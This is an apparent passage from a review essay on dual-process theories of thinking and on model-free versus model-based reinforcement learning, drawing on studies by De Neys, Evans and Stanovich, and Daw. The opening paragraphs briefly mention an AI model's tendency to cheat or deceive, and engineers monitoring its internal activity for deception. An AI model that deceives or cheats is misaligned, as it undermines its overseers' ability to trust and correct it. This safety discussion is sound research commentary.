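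If brain research succeeded completely, engineers would know how at least one kind of intelligent being comes to care about others, and might be able to use that in designs nobody has built yet. Success in studying AI directly would be useful sooner. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes engineers turning down a model's tendency to cheat or deceive, and monitoring its internal activity for deception while people use it. But what they learned about one model might not hold for the next. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on much more capable systems, and if companies adopt the brain-like designs that Byrnes expects, researchers may have to redo much of this work. Even then, they could read, change and rerun the new networks.

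For AI systems that companies are building now, studying them directly therefore deserves more time and money. Brain research makes more sense as a precaution for later designs, especially if it focuses on motives. Mineault and colleagues also suggest applying the tools for examining AI to computer models of brain areas, where researchers can run experiments that would be impossible in an animal.

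However, brain research could make AI more powerful before it makes it safer. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that most past work combining neuroscience and AI aimed at greater capability. They prefer research that improves safety without adding much capability, but the two are hard to separate. People learn from far less information than large language models do, and the researchers hope to make AI safer by copying, among other things, the assumptions that make this possible. An AI with the same assumptions might behave more predictably, but it would also learn faster. Some people have hoped that simulating whole brains would be a safer path to powerful AI because it would be slow and expensive enough to give everyone warning, but Mineault and colleagues point out that rough simulations might speed up work on the next ones.

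If Byrnes is right about how the brain is organised, funders could reduce this risk by paying for research on the steering part and not the learning part. But brain-mapping tools help with both, since a faster way to trace circuits in the hypothalamus would also work in the cortex. AI has advanced so quickly with so little help from neuroscience that the added danger may be small, but nobody can estimate it well without knowing what the research would find. Studying AI directly has the same problem, because the engineers in *The Beauty of Something Grown* who could make a model more honest by adjusting its internal workings could use the same knowledge to make it more capable.

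## Whether human thinking comes in two kinds

We can copy the brain's arrangement between two systems, or compare it with an AI system, only if the brain has two systems. The reader who objected to *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* doubted that System 1 and System 2 are distinct. Many psychologists share this doubt, including some who helped popularize the terms.

### Whether the features occur together

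If thinking comes in two kinds, the features that psychologists list for each kind should occur together, as feathers, beaks and egg-laying do in birds. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, examined four of these features: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient, meaning that it takes little mental effort. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. In the strictest version of the theory, only two of these combinations occur. A process is either unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, or conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient.

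Melnikoff and Bargh pointed out that nobody had shown that these features correlate, and they collected examples that mix them. Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* goes through several. A skilled typist finds the keys without conscious monitoring but never starts typing a sentence unintentionally, so typing is both unconscious and intentional. Speech is similar, because people know very little about how they put a sentence together, yet they usually speak only when they intend to.

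A more awkward example is a puzzle that writers often use to introduce System 1. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

The wrong answer, 10 cents, seems to be uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think first of 8 cents or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, because it comes to mind only when somebody is trying to solve the puzzle. A proofreader checking the same sentences for spelling mistakes would probably not think of 10 cents. Many people can also explain that they got the answer by taking $1.00 away from $1.10, so it isn't clearly unconscious.

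Melnikoff and Bargh found the same mixture in one of the classic biases that Kahneman studied with Amos Tversky. More English words have K as their third letter than begin with K, but people judge the opposite because words that begin with K are easier to recall. The mistake is hard to resist, but people make it only when they set out to estimate the numbers. Other examples show that unconscious thinking need not be efficient. Someone can slowly learn the solution to a task without being able to state it, even though a spoken rule would have taught it much faster.

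These examples show that a mental process can have some of the features without the others, but not how often this happens. "Bird" is still a useful category even though ostriches can't fly. Finding out whether there are two clusters would require measuring the features across a large and fair sample of mental processes, which Melnikoff and Bargh didn't do. They were right that supporters had assumed the clusters without testing them. But a handful of examples is not nearly enough to support their own view that the features are probably not correlated at all, or their description of the two types as a "convenient and seductive myth".

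### The narrower claim

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, had already dropped most of the features on the list. They were answering critics such as Keren and Schul, who in 2009 had doubted that the features were perfectly correlated and called the theories unclear and poorly supported. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had calculated that if six pairs of features were perfectly correlated, 62 of the 64 possible combinations should never occur. Evans and Stanovich replied that no theory in psychology could pass such a test, and that no particular theorist had proposed it.

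They defined Type 2 processing by its use of working memory and its support for hypothetical thinking. Type 1 processing is autonomous, which means that it runs whenever something triggers it and needs no controlled attention. The other features on the list, including speed and consciousness, at most tend to accompany one type under certain conditions.

Hypothetical thinking requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. Sotala gives the example of someone who sees an apple in a tree and imagines knocking it down with a stone. The person can picture the apple falling without believing it has fallen, because the imagined apple is a copy, separate from the mind's record of the real one. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2012) treats the ability to maintain this separation as the main mark of Type 2 processing. The gym-goer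 used this ability when she imagined lying in bed two weeks later with the training already paid for.

This definition explains some of the old list. Working memory holds very little, so thinking that depends on it tends to be slow and to proceed one step at a time. People with more working memory also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so high scorers should be better at this kind of thinking. But the definition doesn't imply that Type 2 thinking is correct or that Type 1 thinking is biased. An experienced sports fan can predict results quite well without reflecting, and a careful reasoner may apply the wrong rule. Evans and Stanovich expect Type 1 to do well where familiar cues are reliable, and badly where someone has arranged the cues to exploit it, as supermarkets do when they plan their shelves.

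Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson (2018) replied to *The Mythical Number Two* in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. They wrote that the earlier paper attacked a view they had explicitly rejected, and that a dual-process theory could rest on a single difference. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in a rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else cannot predict anything, and so does not amount to a theory. They also quoted papers by each of the five except Thompson. In 2017, for example, De Neys had described Type 1 as fast, autonomous and unconscious, and Type 2 as conscious, controlled and relatively slow.

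The quotations are embarrassing and suggest that even experts find it hard to stop sorting thinking into two clusters. But it is unfair to Evans and Stanovich to say that the narrower theory predicts nothing, because they expect correlations and try to say when these will appear. If an answer depends on working memory, people should give it less often when they have to remember something else at the same time. Researchers have tested this on arguments whose logic conflicts with common sense.

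In one of these arguments, the premises are that no nutritional things are inexpensive and that some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. The conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional follows from these premises, but it sounds wrong. In another, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes sounds right but does not follow. The table shows how many people accepted arguments of each kind in experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard.

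| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

On average, logic made a difference of 32 percentage points and believability a difference of 47. In other experiments, when people worked against the clock or while doing a memory task, logic had a smaller effect and believability a larger one. If the pressure had simply made people guess, both effects would have shrunk.

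This is good evidence that following the logic takes more working memory than following common sense. It is weaker evidence that these are different kinds of thinking, because a single process that combines all the available cues might also rely on the easiest ones when time is short. Evans and Stanovich find this single-process explanation implausible, partly because people who reason correctly can usually explain how, while Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has explained a wrong answer by saying the conclusion was believable.

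Even if the narrower claim is true, it doesn't support the comparison with AI oversight, which needs a single, older system with aims of its own. Type 1, as Evans and Stanovich define it, includes the regulation of emotion, inborn responses, unnoticed learning and skills practised until they become automatic. These share autonomy and perhaps nothing else, so Stanovich renamed them "the autonomous set of systems". A set that includes both disgust and reading is not a single overseer, and much of it is no older than the person's schooling.

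Evans and Stanovich still believe that humans have a "new mind" for hypothetical thought alongside an older one based on instinct and association. That gives the essay some support, but a new ability need not come with new aims. Stanovich divides Type 2 thinking into two levels. The lower level is the capacity to keep an imagined situation separate from reality, which intelligence tests largely measure. The higher level consists of goals and habits of thought, such as a tendency to consider the consequences before acting. Someone can be very good at hypothetical thinking but seldom do it, so the gym-goer's ability to imagine does not explain why she used it to get out of bed.

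### Answering the same question twice

De Neys and Thompson signed the reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, but their own experiments have probably weakened the popular account more than Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism did. In that account, a person who solves the bat-and-ball puzzle first thinks of 10 cents, then reflects and corrects the mistake. Experimenters can test this by asking for one answer before reflection and another after it.

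*Fast logic?*, by Bago and De Neys, reports four experiments in which people first had to answer a problem immediately. A tight deadline and a second task, such as remembering something, made reflection difficult. People then saw the same problem again and could take as long as they liked over their final answer. If good reasoning depends on correction, people whose final answer is right should usually have given a wrong one first.

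*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle, in which many people who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, after reflection had also given it at first. De Neys reports the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in choices about sharing money. People who decide after reflection that it is right to sacrifice one life to save five have usually said so in their hurried first answer.

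These results are easy to exaggerate because, as *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* notes, correct final answers to such puzzles are infrequent. Suppose 20 out of 100 people give 5 cents as their final answer, and 14 of those 20 also gave it at first. Then 70 percent of the people who solved the puzzle had no mistake to correct, but 80 people still got it wrong with unlimited time. Those numbers would support the claim that good reasoners often have good intuitions, but not that most people's intuitions about the puzzle are right.

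Experiments that prevent reflection give a better idea of how much it adds. In one of the largest, Lawson, Larrick and Soll used a wide range of classic bias problems, and accuracy fell from 62 to 52 percent. People with little chance to reflect therefore still gave about five-sixths as many correct answers. A meta-analysis of cooperation experiments found an even smaller effect, with people making about 3 percent more cooperative choices when they had less opportunity to deliberate. Thompson and colleagues (2018) point out that people can also give logical answers under very tight deadlines in problems that set probability against a stereotype.

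Even people who get the answer wrong show signs of logical intuition. In one problem, people choose which of two trays to draw a marble from, and a red marble wins a prize. The small tray has 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and the better chance. People who wrongly choose the large tray in the first version tend to take longer and feel less sure than people do in the control version. Some studies have failed to find this effect. Where it appears, it often persists when people have no chance to deliberate, which suggests that the proportions had some influence on them even though they chose by the number of red marbles.

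A defender of the older view can argue that people deliberated briefly before the deadline. De Neys admits that he can't rule this out, because no theory defines how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. Shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks have usually not changed the results, but a critic could always ask for a harder test. This is a weakness in the experiments, and a greater one in a theory that has no clear boundary between the two kinds of thinking.

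Quick, correct answers may also come from a shortcut. Valid arguments may differ from invalid ones in superficial ways, and people may respond to those differences without working through the logic. When Bago and De Neys asked for reasons, people often struggled to justify a correct first answer, but could usually justify the same answer after reflection. Similarly, the chess program finds some moves in a table and others by search, and both procedures can arrive at the same move. These experiments therefore show that experimenters can't tell from the answer which process a person used, but not that intuition and deliberation are the same process.

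*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper from October 2026, concludes that the distinction between the two types now explains less, because sensitivity to logic no longer sets Type 2 apart. Cognitive ability may stop setting it apart too. Early evidence suggests that people who do better on tests of cognitive capacity give better first answers, and aren't just better at correcting bad ones. If that holds up, another entry in the table of System 1 features, independence from general intelligence, is wrong for at least some intuitions.

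### How anyone knows when to stop and think

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) uses these findings to criticize most dual-process theories. These theories assume what De Neys calls exclusivity, the idea that when answers conflict, one of them is available only through deliberation. He argues that theories with this assumption cannot explain how people switch from one kind of thinking to the other. A person who is about to say "10 cents" needs some sign that the answer deserves a second look. De Neys considers the usual suggestions for what that sign could be and rejects them all.

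| Suggested explanation | De Neys's objection |
|---|---|
| System 2 steps in when its answer conflicts with System 1's | It would have to be running already to have an answer |
| System 2 makes a quick, cheap check | If the check is good enough to find the better answer, the expensive thinking is unnecessary; if not, the check can't detect the conflict |
| A third system compares the two answers | It still needs System 2's answer to make the comparison |
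| Both systems run all the time | This wastes effort on easy questions, and the fast answer must either wait for the slow one or go unchecked |
| People never switch unless something outside prompts them | This is consistent, but it leaves out everyone who reaches the better answer unaided |

People can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, which weakens the objection to a quick check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.10, the total is $1.20, which is too high. And because 7 × 4 is 28, 17 × 24 must end in 8, so 406 can't be right. But something still has to prompt the check, and most people who say "10 cents" never make it, so De Neys's question remains.

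His own proposal is that the conflict arises between intuitions. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and System 1 continually calculates a person's uncertainty from the difference between the two strongest:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

If U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 in the marble example. For one person, "choose the large tray" has a strength of 0.8 and "choose the small tray" only 0.2. His U is 0.4, so he takes the large tray with at most a slight doubt. Another person remembers her lessons on fractions better, so her strengths are 0.8 and 0.7. Her U is 0.9, so she stops to think, and suppresses her attraction to the large tray until its strength falls to 0.3. Now U is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so she stops deliberating and chooses the small tray.

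De Neys's account explains when deliberation ends as well as when it begins, which earlier theories mostly ignored. It also allows that deliberation can go wrong, since someone may spend the extra time justifying the intuition they already prefer, as the participants in Wason and Evans's card experiment did when they defended their choices.

The formula is a first sketch, as De Neys says. It gives the same maximum uncertainty (U) to two very weak intuitions, at 0.1 each, as to two very strong ones, at 0.9 each. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would give 0.01 in the weak case and 0.81 in the strong one. But a person who meets a completely unfamiliar question has no intuitions about it, so both strengths are 0. The original formula then gives an uncertainty of 1, which makes the person think hard, while the revised formula would give 0, so people would never deliberate about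 completely unfamiliar questions.

Nobody has yet measured the strengths of these intuitions directly, either. De Neys thinks that people acquire logical intuitions through practice, as when children learn fractions until the answers come automatically, but he concedes there is little direct evidence for this. If he is right, the part of the mind that controls when a person deliberates consists largely of things that person has learned. That fits badly with the idea that an old animal brain controls when planning determines what a person does.

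### One process or two

De Neys's criticism applies whether there is one kind of thinking or two, and he doesn't claim that there is only one. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer do make that claim, arguing that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules and that the same rules can serve for either. Evans and Stanovich answer that any mental process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so rule-following can't show whether the mechanisms are the same. They are right about that, but better evidence for the single-process view has since appeared.

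In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) analysed 61,604 choices by 249 people. In each trial, four sources predicted whether two company shares would do well or badly, and the screen showed how often each source was right, for example in 78 cases out of 100. People earned money by picking the share that probability theory favoured. They had also taken a test of how readily they resisted tempting wrong answers, made up of seven puzzles like the one about the bat and ball.

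Glöckner and Jekel compared the choices with a model in which the sources and the two options form a network. In the model, activation spreads back and forth until one interpretation fits together well enough, and people deliberate only if none does. The model correctly predicted 84 percent of the choices made by people who scored 0 on the puzzles, and 91 percent for those who scored 7. More reflective people made more rational choices (a correlation of 0.32), but they took no longer and were no more confident. Less reflective people were no more likely to use simple shortcuts, such as following the most reliable source and ignoring the others.

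Glöckner and Jekel conclude that everyone used the same process and that reflective people used it more consistently. This seriously challenges the idea that reflective people think in a different way, but the task contained nothing misleading, so it may not have called for the kind of correction that dual-process theories are mainly about. Only seven people scored 0 on the puzzles, and puzzle scores correlated strongly with intelligence (0.62). The experiment also compared different people rather than two ways of thinking in the same person. An earlier study did compare the two ways of thinking, by telling people either to follow their intuition or to deliberate. Those who deliberated fitted the network model even more closely, which is hard to explain if deliberation replaces the intuitive process with another one.

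Another approach builds both possibilities into one kind of model. In a race model, evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen. Purcell (2025) added features of dual-system theories to such a model and tested six versions on data from the two-answer experiments. This lets researchers ask more precisely whether hurried and unhurried answers come from different mechanisms or from the same mechanism with different settings, such as a lower threshold.

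Brain imaging provides mixed evidence for two kinds of thinking. Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which people who followed an argument's logic when it conflicted with their beliefs showed more activity in the right prefrontal cortex, an area involved in control. In another study they cite, choosing to receive money later was associated with frontal areas, and choosing to receive it immediately with the limbic system. But *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people activated common networks whether they judged facial expressions intuitively or deliberately.

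Neither result can settle whether human thinking comes in two kinds, even if the scans are reliable. Two areas can carry out the same procedure on different material, as the two chips did in the chess example, and one area can carry out two procedures. The choice of task also strongly affects the results, because money and faces make different demands on the brain however a person thinks about them.

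*Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, a September 2026 review, still reports broad agreement that there are two modes of thinking, along with disputes about how they interact and whether their features belong to coherent systems. The agreement is therefore mainly on the undisputed point that thinking sometimes feels easy and sometimes hard.

### Whether the names mean the same thing

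Güss and Powell list nine pairs of names that psychologists have given this difference, including automatic and controlled, heuristic and analytic, intuitive and deliberate, and Freud's unconscious and conscious. They suspect researchers invent new names partly because a successful one makes its inventor famous. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names.

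To test this, Güss and Powell wrote a short definition of each term and gave them to a language model trained on scientific papers. The model turns each definition into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow. The closer two arrows are in direction, the closer their similarity score is to 1. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, and 90 percent were above 0.80. The average was 0.87 among the terms for fast thinking and 0.83 among the terms for slow thinking. Güss and Powell conclude that the terms mean very nearly the same thing.

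However, the comparison lacks a control. They never compared the definitions of fast thinking with those of slow thinking, because papers tend to discuss the two together and this would have raised the scores artificially. That concern is fair, but without such a comparison nobody can tell whether 0.87 is high. "Fast and effortless" might score nearly as well against "slow and effortful". The list also begins with Kant's distinction between knowledge that depends on experience and knowledge that does not, which is about how people can justify what they know, not how quickly they think.

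More importantly, similar definitions don't prove that researchers have studied the same process. Melnikoff and Bargh could accept all the scores, since their complaint is that psychologists use the same words for different things. A reader who treats the labels as interchangeable will assume that whatever is automatic must also be unconscious and intuitive, which the typist example shows is wrong.

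Evans and Stanovich changed "System" to "Type" to discourage this kind of assumption. Güss and Powell object, correctly, that both terms mean nothing to a reader who hasn't learned the theory. But a descriptive label such as "unconscious" has the opposite fault, because readers think they already understand it. Authors at least have to define "Type 1", though it would help more if they then kept to the definition.

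Evans goes further and doubts that a single system underlies Type 2 thinking. Reasoning about abstract symbols uses different parts of the brain from reasoning about familiar subjects, which also involves areas that process meaning. In a 2012 chapter that Sotala quotes, Evans compares Type 2 systems to "ad hoc committees" that form to deal with a particular problem and then disband. Some fast, unconscious process must bring these systems together, so he thinks the feeling of choosing one's own thoughts is an illusion. Like De Neys's account, his rules out a conscious System 2 that monitors the mind and decides when to intervene.

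### Slow thinking made of fast steps

Sotala's account suggests that the members of such a committee might be nearly automatic steps, such as 10 × 24 = 240 in his example of 17 × 24. Working memory links these steps together. The calculation is Type 2 because the person must also keep the original problem separate from its parts and trigger the steps in the right order.

Sotala tests this on the first ten activities that Kahneman assigns to System 2. When someone counts how often the letter "a" appears on a page, recognising each "a" is automatic, and working memory keeps the running total. Someone who walks faster than usual keeps comparing their speed with the speed they want, while automatic processes adjust their leg movements. Sotala isn't sure what happens when people search their memory to identify a strange sound. His analysis relies heavily on introspection, which is a poor guide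 to processes people can't observe in themselves. But it doesn't assume anything very surprising, because Evans and Stanovich's definition already makes working memory essential to Type 2, and the contents of working memory have to come from somewhere.

Sotala's account also explains why deliberation doesn't always prevent bias. When asked how popular a president will be in six months, many people instead answer how popular the president is now. Someone who has read about this mistake can learn a rule for correcting it, but they can't apply the rule until a fast, automatic process recognises that kind of question. People can learn bad rules in the same way. In principle, someone could learn to replace 4 with 5 whenever they thought of 2 + 2.

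The difference between fast and slow thinking still matters. A machine that can only look up answers in a table can't solve a problem that isn't in the table. If engineers add a small memory and a way to use one result to find the next, the same table can help solve a vast number of new problems. Human planning may have become powerful in a similar way. But the addition is a new way of using the old steps, and it doesn't imply a second agent with its own aims.

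This fits Byrnes's picture of the gym-goer fairly well, since he also treats her conflict as one between thoughts, whose appeal comes from the same inborn drives. It fits the picture of a trusted planner and a suspicious older brain much less well, because the planner would consist mostly of the processes that are supposed to supervise it. The psychological evidence so far supports a difference in how much people use working memory and imagine alternatives, but gives little reason to believe in two separate minds. It can't show what procedure the brain uses to choose an action, so some researchers prefer a distinction they can write as equations, between choosing by the stored value of past actions and working out the consequences of each possible action.

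## Whether mathematical terms can replace "System 1" and "System 2"

Experimenters can put a rat off the food it works for by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. If they then return the lever but deliver no food, a moderately trained rat presses much less, while a rat with long training keeps pressing. Drummond and Niv (2024) connect this difference to two old theories of learning. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so the rat doesn't need to know what the lever produces. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to, so a rat should press less if it stops wanting the food or if the lever stops producing it. Psychologists call behavior goal-directed if it changes in these tests and habitual if it doesn't.

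Brain damage can remove either kind of behavior and leave the other. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, rats still take the food's value into account even after long training.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained these results with two procedures from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. Model-free control relies on stored values, while model-based control works out consequences. Researchers can calculate what each procedure would do.

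### Two ways to value an action

A model-free learner stores a number, Q(s, a), for the reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. It corrects this number after each step, using a rule that *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives in this form:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × δ × e(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the learner takes there. As in the basic reward rule, δ is the reward prediction error, or surprise, and α is the learning rate. The last term, e(s, a), determines how much of the correction applies to each action. It is 1 for the latest action, λ (a number between 0 and 1) for the action one step earlier, and 0 for actions the learner didn't take.

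A model-based learner instead stores a map of what leads to what, and calculates the value when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The learner multiplies this probability by the value of the best action in s′, then adds up the results (Σ) for every s′ that could follow. A final situation has no further actions to choose from, so its value is R(s), the chance of a reward there.

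A rat in these experiments has to press the lever and then go to the food tray. If the food is worth 1 and both steps always work, both methods assign a value of 1 to pressing the lever. When the food becomes worthless, the model-based value drops to 0 as soon as the rat uses its map to recalculate it. The model-free value stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever and experiences the result, which is why experimenters withhold the food during the test.

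Planning adapts faster but requires far more calculation. With three possible actions at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-step plans. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain estimates how uncertain each method's answer is and uses the more certain one. In their simulations, planning was more reliable early in training because each new experience immediately improved the whole map. With practice, stored values caught up, while planning still suffered from errors that built up at each step of the search. The simulated rats therefore came to rely on stored values to press the lever. They kept using planning to move to the food tray, which is only one step from the reward, and when two actions produced different foods. Real rats behave in much the same way, although the evidence about the food tray is limited.

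This theory does not support the idea of an old system with its own aims. Daw, Niv and Dayan contrast it with accounts in which emotional impulses interfere with a rational planner, and write that "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends". The overtrained rat acts on a number that is out of date, and no part of it still wants the pellets. If the gym-goer stayed in bed for a similar reason, her two systems had the same goals but different estimates of the facts, so one did not need to align the other.

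### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a game designed so that the two methods lead to different choices. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink pair of options 70 percent of the time and a blue pair 30 percent of the time, while B usually leads to the blue pair. The player then picks one option from that pair and either wins money or doesn't. The four options' chances of paying drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the player has to keep learning.

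Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. Before this, the best pink option was worth 0.4 to the player and the best blue one 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the win raises the blue option by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) to 0.6. A model-based player now calculates:

A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

B = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

A has just led to a win, but this player switches to B because B is the better way to get back to blue. Before the win, the same calculation favoured A by 0.34 to 0.26.

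A model-free player has no map, only a stored value for each symbol. Suppose A and B both start at 0.4, and the learning rate and λ are both 0.5. The player chooses A and lands on a blue option worth 0.2. This is 0.2 less than A's value, so A falls by half the difference, to 0.3. The player then wins 1, which is 0.8 more than the blue option's value. The full correction would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but λ passes only half of it back to A, which rises by 0.2 to 0.5. B is still at 0.4, so this player chooses A again.

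| Last trial | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, win | more likely to repeat the symbol | more likely to repeat the symbol |
| Usual colour, no win | less likely | less likely |
| Unusual colour, win | more likely | less likely |
| Unusual colour, no win | less likely | more likely |

Daw and colleagues also allowed for players who combine the two methods:

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

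The weight w is the model-based share, from 0 for a purely model-free player to 1 for a purely model-based one. A player in the example with a w of 0.39 would value A at 0.48 and B at 0.45, and would probably choose A again. A player with a w above about 0.56 would value B more than A.

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each in a brain scanner. As a group, they were more likely to repeat a symbol after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the symbol had led to its usual colour, which should matter only to a player using model-based learning. The first effect was positive in 14 people, the second in 10, and both in 7. The median weight on model-based learning, w, was 0.39, which left a weight of 61 percent on model-free learning for the typical player. People also tended to repeat the same symbol whether or not they had won, which neither method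 explains.

### A brain signal that mixed both

Daw and colleagues used brain scans to look for the source of the model-free part of the mixture. Researchers had linked the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to model-free prediction errors. If this region belonged to a separate model-free system, its activity should not have reflected the map, even in people who were planning. Daw and colleagues found that its signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, and that it was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based.

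They suggested that planning might help train the stored values. A planner could work out that B is better and pass the result on, and the model-free part could then choose B without planning again. This would explain how two systems that work separately after brain damage could share a signal in a healthy brain. It would also mean that a quick, unplanned choice can reflect earlier planning.

Many researchers regarded the ventral striatum as purely model-free until results in 2011 pointed to a mixture of model-free and model-based signals. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) casts doubt on that mixture. It identifies flaws in the earlier analyses and, with more appropriate ones, finds no evidence of model-free prediction errors in the region.

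Recordings from individual neurons give more support to the original distinction. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded 661 neurons in two monkeys playing a version of the game. All four regions they examined carried both model-based and model-free values. Model-based signals were strong in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate, a part of the striatum. After an unusual transition in the game, the caudate's values for the two first choices swapped, as the calculation for A and B above would require. Neurons in the caudate and the neighbouring putamen also responded positively to the latest reward and negatively to the one before, a pattern that resembles a model-free prediction error.

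Both kinds of calculation seem to show up in the monkey brain, but they don't divide neatly between cortex and striatum. The caudate, which is part of the striatum, showed signs of both. Daw, Niv and Dayan had already warned in 2005 that the competition might be between loops that each include cortex and striatum, so this result counts more against the popular division between the two regions than against their theory.

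### Players who misunderstood the game

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare set out to study how the placement of symbols on the screen affects habits. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they report results that neither method could explain, with wins sometimes making people less likely to repeat a choice. They decided that their players must have misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract symbols with a story. In one version, magic carpets carry a musician to one of two mountains, and in another, spaceships travel to planets. Both stories gave a reason for the unusual journeys.

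A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare compares the results with those of earlier experiments.

| Version of the game | Players | Median w |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2011 | 17 | 0.39 |
| Larger repeat, 2016 | 206 | 0.27 |
| Two story versions | 45 in all | 0.76 and 0.79 |

The probabilities and rewards were the same as in the original, so planning was no more profitable than before, but players understood the task better. In the full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that people who receive clear instructions show little or no simple model-free influence.

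They also showed how a pure planner can look like a mixture. One of their simulated players planned every choice but learned much less from unusual journeys (a learning rate of 0.2) than from usual ones (0.8). If a win makes this player 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after a usual journey, but only 5 points less likely after an unusual one, then averaged over the two kinds of journey, a win makes repeating 7.5 points more likely. The standard analysis treats any such average effect as model-free learning, although the player never used a stored value for the first choice. Another simulated planner wrongly believed that one of the first symbols brought bad luck at the second stage, and the analysis misclassified it too.

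Researchers can also mistake model-free play for planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that, under certain conditions, small changes to the game make a purely model-free player produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning. How far a value of w can be trusted therefore depends on whether the player used one of the two methods, or a blend of them, with the correct map.

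### What defenders of the distinction can say

The most natural reply is that people need to know how a task works before they can use that knowledge to plan. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) had people start the game without an explanation of its structure. The players' choices were mostly model-free at first, and became much more model-based once the researchers explained the game. On this view, good instructions remove the conditions in which people rely on model-free learning, rather than showing that it was an illusion. These conditions are common outside the laboratory, where animals and people usually have to find out how the world works without instructions.

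The effect of instructions may also be smaller than it first appeared. When other researchers gave the magic carpet story to 59 new players, they again found a mixture, even after excluding the few who failed questions about the rules. A second group of 59 always saw each option in the same place on the screen, so they could connect it with a particular hand movement. These players tended more strongly to repeat a choice after a win, as would be expected if some learning attaches to movements. Confusion doesn't easily explain the difference, since both groups heard the same story.

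Recent research has generally kept the two-part framework. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that people adjust how much they plan according to what the environment demands. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions in alcohol use disorder* (2025) found an average w of 0.63, which it called a mixture. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control in daily life* (June 2026) used a spaceship version of the game to study temptations like the one that kept the gym-goer in bed.

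Finding a w between 0 and 1 in another group of players can't settle the dispute, because planners who misunderstand the task would produce one too. The monkey data are better evidence because the neurons carried both kinds of signal, though the calculation of those values again started from the standard model. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) tracked people's hand movements as they chose and found signs that they knew how the task worked even when their choices didn't look model-based. People can apparently understand the task without using that knowledge to choose, so a low w doesn't prove that they misunderstand it.

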